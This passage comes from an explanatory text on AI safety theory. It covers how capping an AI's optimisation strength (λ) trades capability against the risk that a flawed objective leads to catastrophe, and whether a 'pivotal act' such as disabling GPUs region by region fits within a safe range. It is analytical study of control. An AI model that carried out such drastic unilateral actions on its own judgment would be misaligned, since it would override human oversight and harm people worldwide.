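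According to Goldilocks' Law, however little information the designers can supply, some objective and some λ will make the AI do better on average than the default. Suppose the default chooses between two plans with equal probability. One is worth 0.4 and the other 0.6, but nobody knows which is which. An objective that combines a faint signal of their true values with unbiased noise will slightly favour the better plan on average. If the signal is a tenth as strong as the true difference, the average value at first rises from 0.5 by about 0.001 for each unit increase in 1/λ.

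The theorem guarantees some improvement but doesn't show how large it can be. It also establishes only that a suitable objective exists, so a given flawed objective may not work. The proof uses an objective whose errors are random, whereas the electricity company's error consistently rewards dangerous behaviour. The improvement is also an average, so, like a guaranteed long-run failure rate, it provides little reassurance about an act that nobody can repeat.

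A pivotal act requires far more than a slight improvement. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that under the default a successful pivotal act has a one-in-a-billion chance and a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance. The act scores 1 and almost every other plan scores 0. The act becomes about as likely as all the useless plans together when λ is about 0.048. The outcome then depends on how well the catastrophe scores.

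| Catastrophe's u | Chance of the pivotal act | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 2% |
| 0.67 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 98% |

As with a quantiliser, the difficulty is that successful pivotal acts are very rare among default plans. If the catastrophe scores 0.9, the act becomes the more likely of the two only when λ is below about 0.014. The operators are then relying on u to rank the act above every catastrophe, although they imposed the limit because they didn't trust u. If a catastrophe scores higher than the act, lowering λ makes the act even less likely relative to that catastrophe.

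A pivotal act therefore fits within the safe range only if an AI can perform it with less capability than it takes for a flawed objective to become catastrophic. Goldilocks' Law doesn't specify either level of capability. Yudkowsky's argument implies that the act needs more capability than is safe, but no one has measured either level.

Marklund and colleagues accept that limiting an AI's capability also limits how much good it can do. They suggest letting the AI keep learning what people want while it works. People could watch and correct it, and it could ask them about outcomes it was unsure of. To use this for a pivotal act, operators would have to choose one slow enough to correct along the way, such as disabling GPUs one region at a time. But once the GPUs in the first region stopped working, people elsewhere would have time to hide theirs or retaliate.
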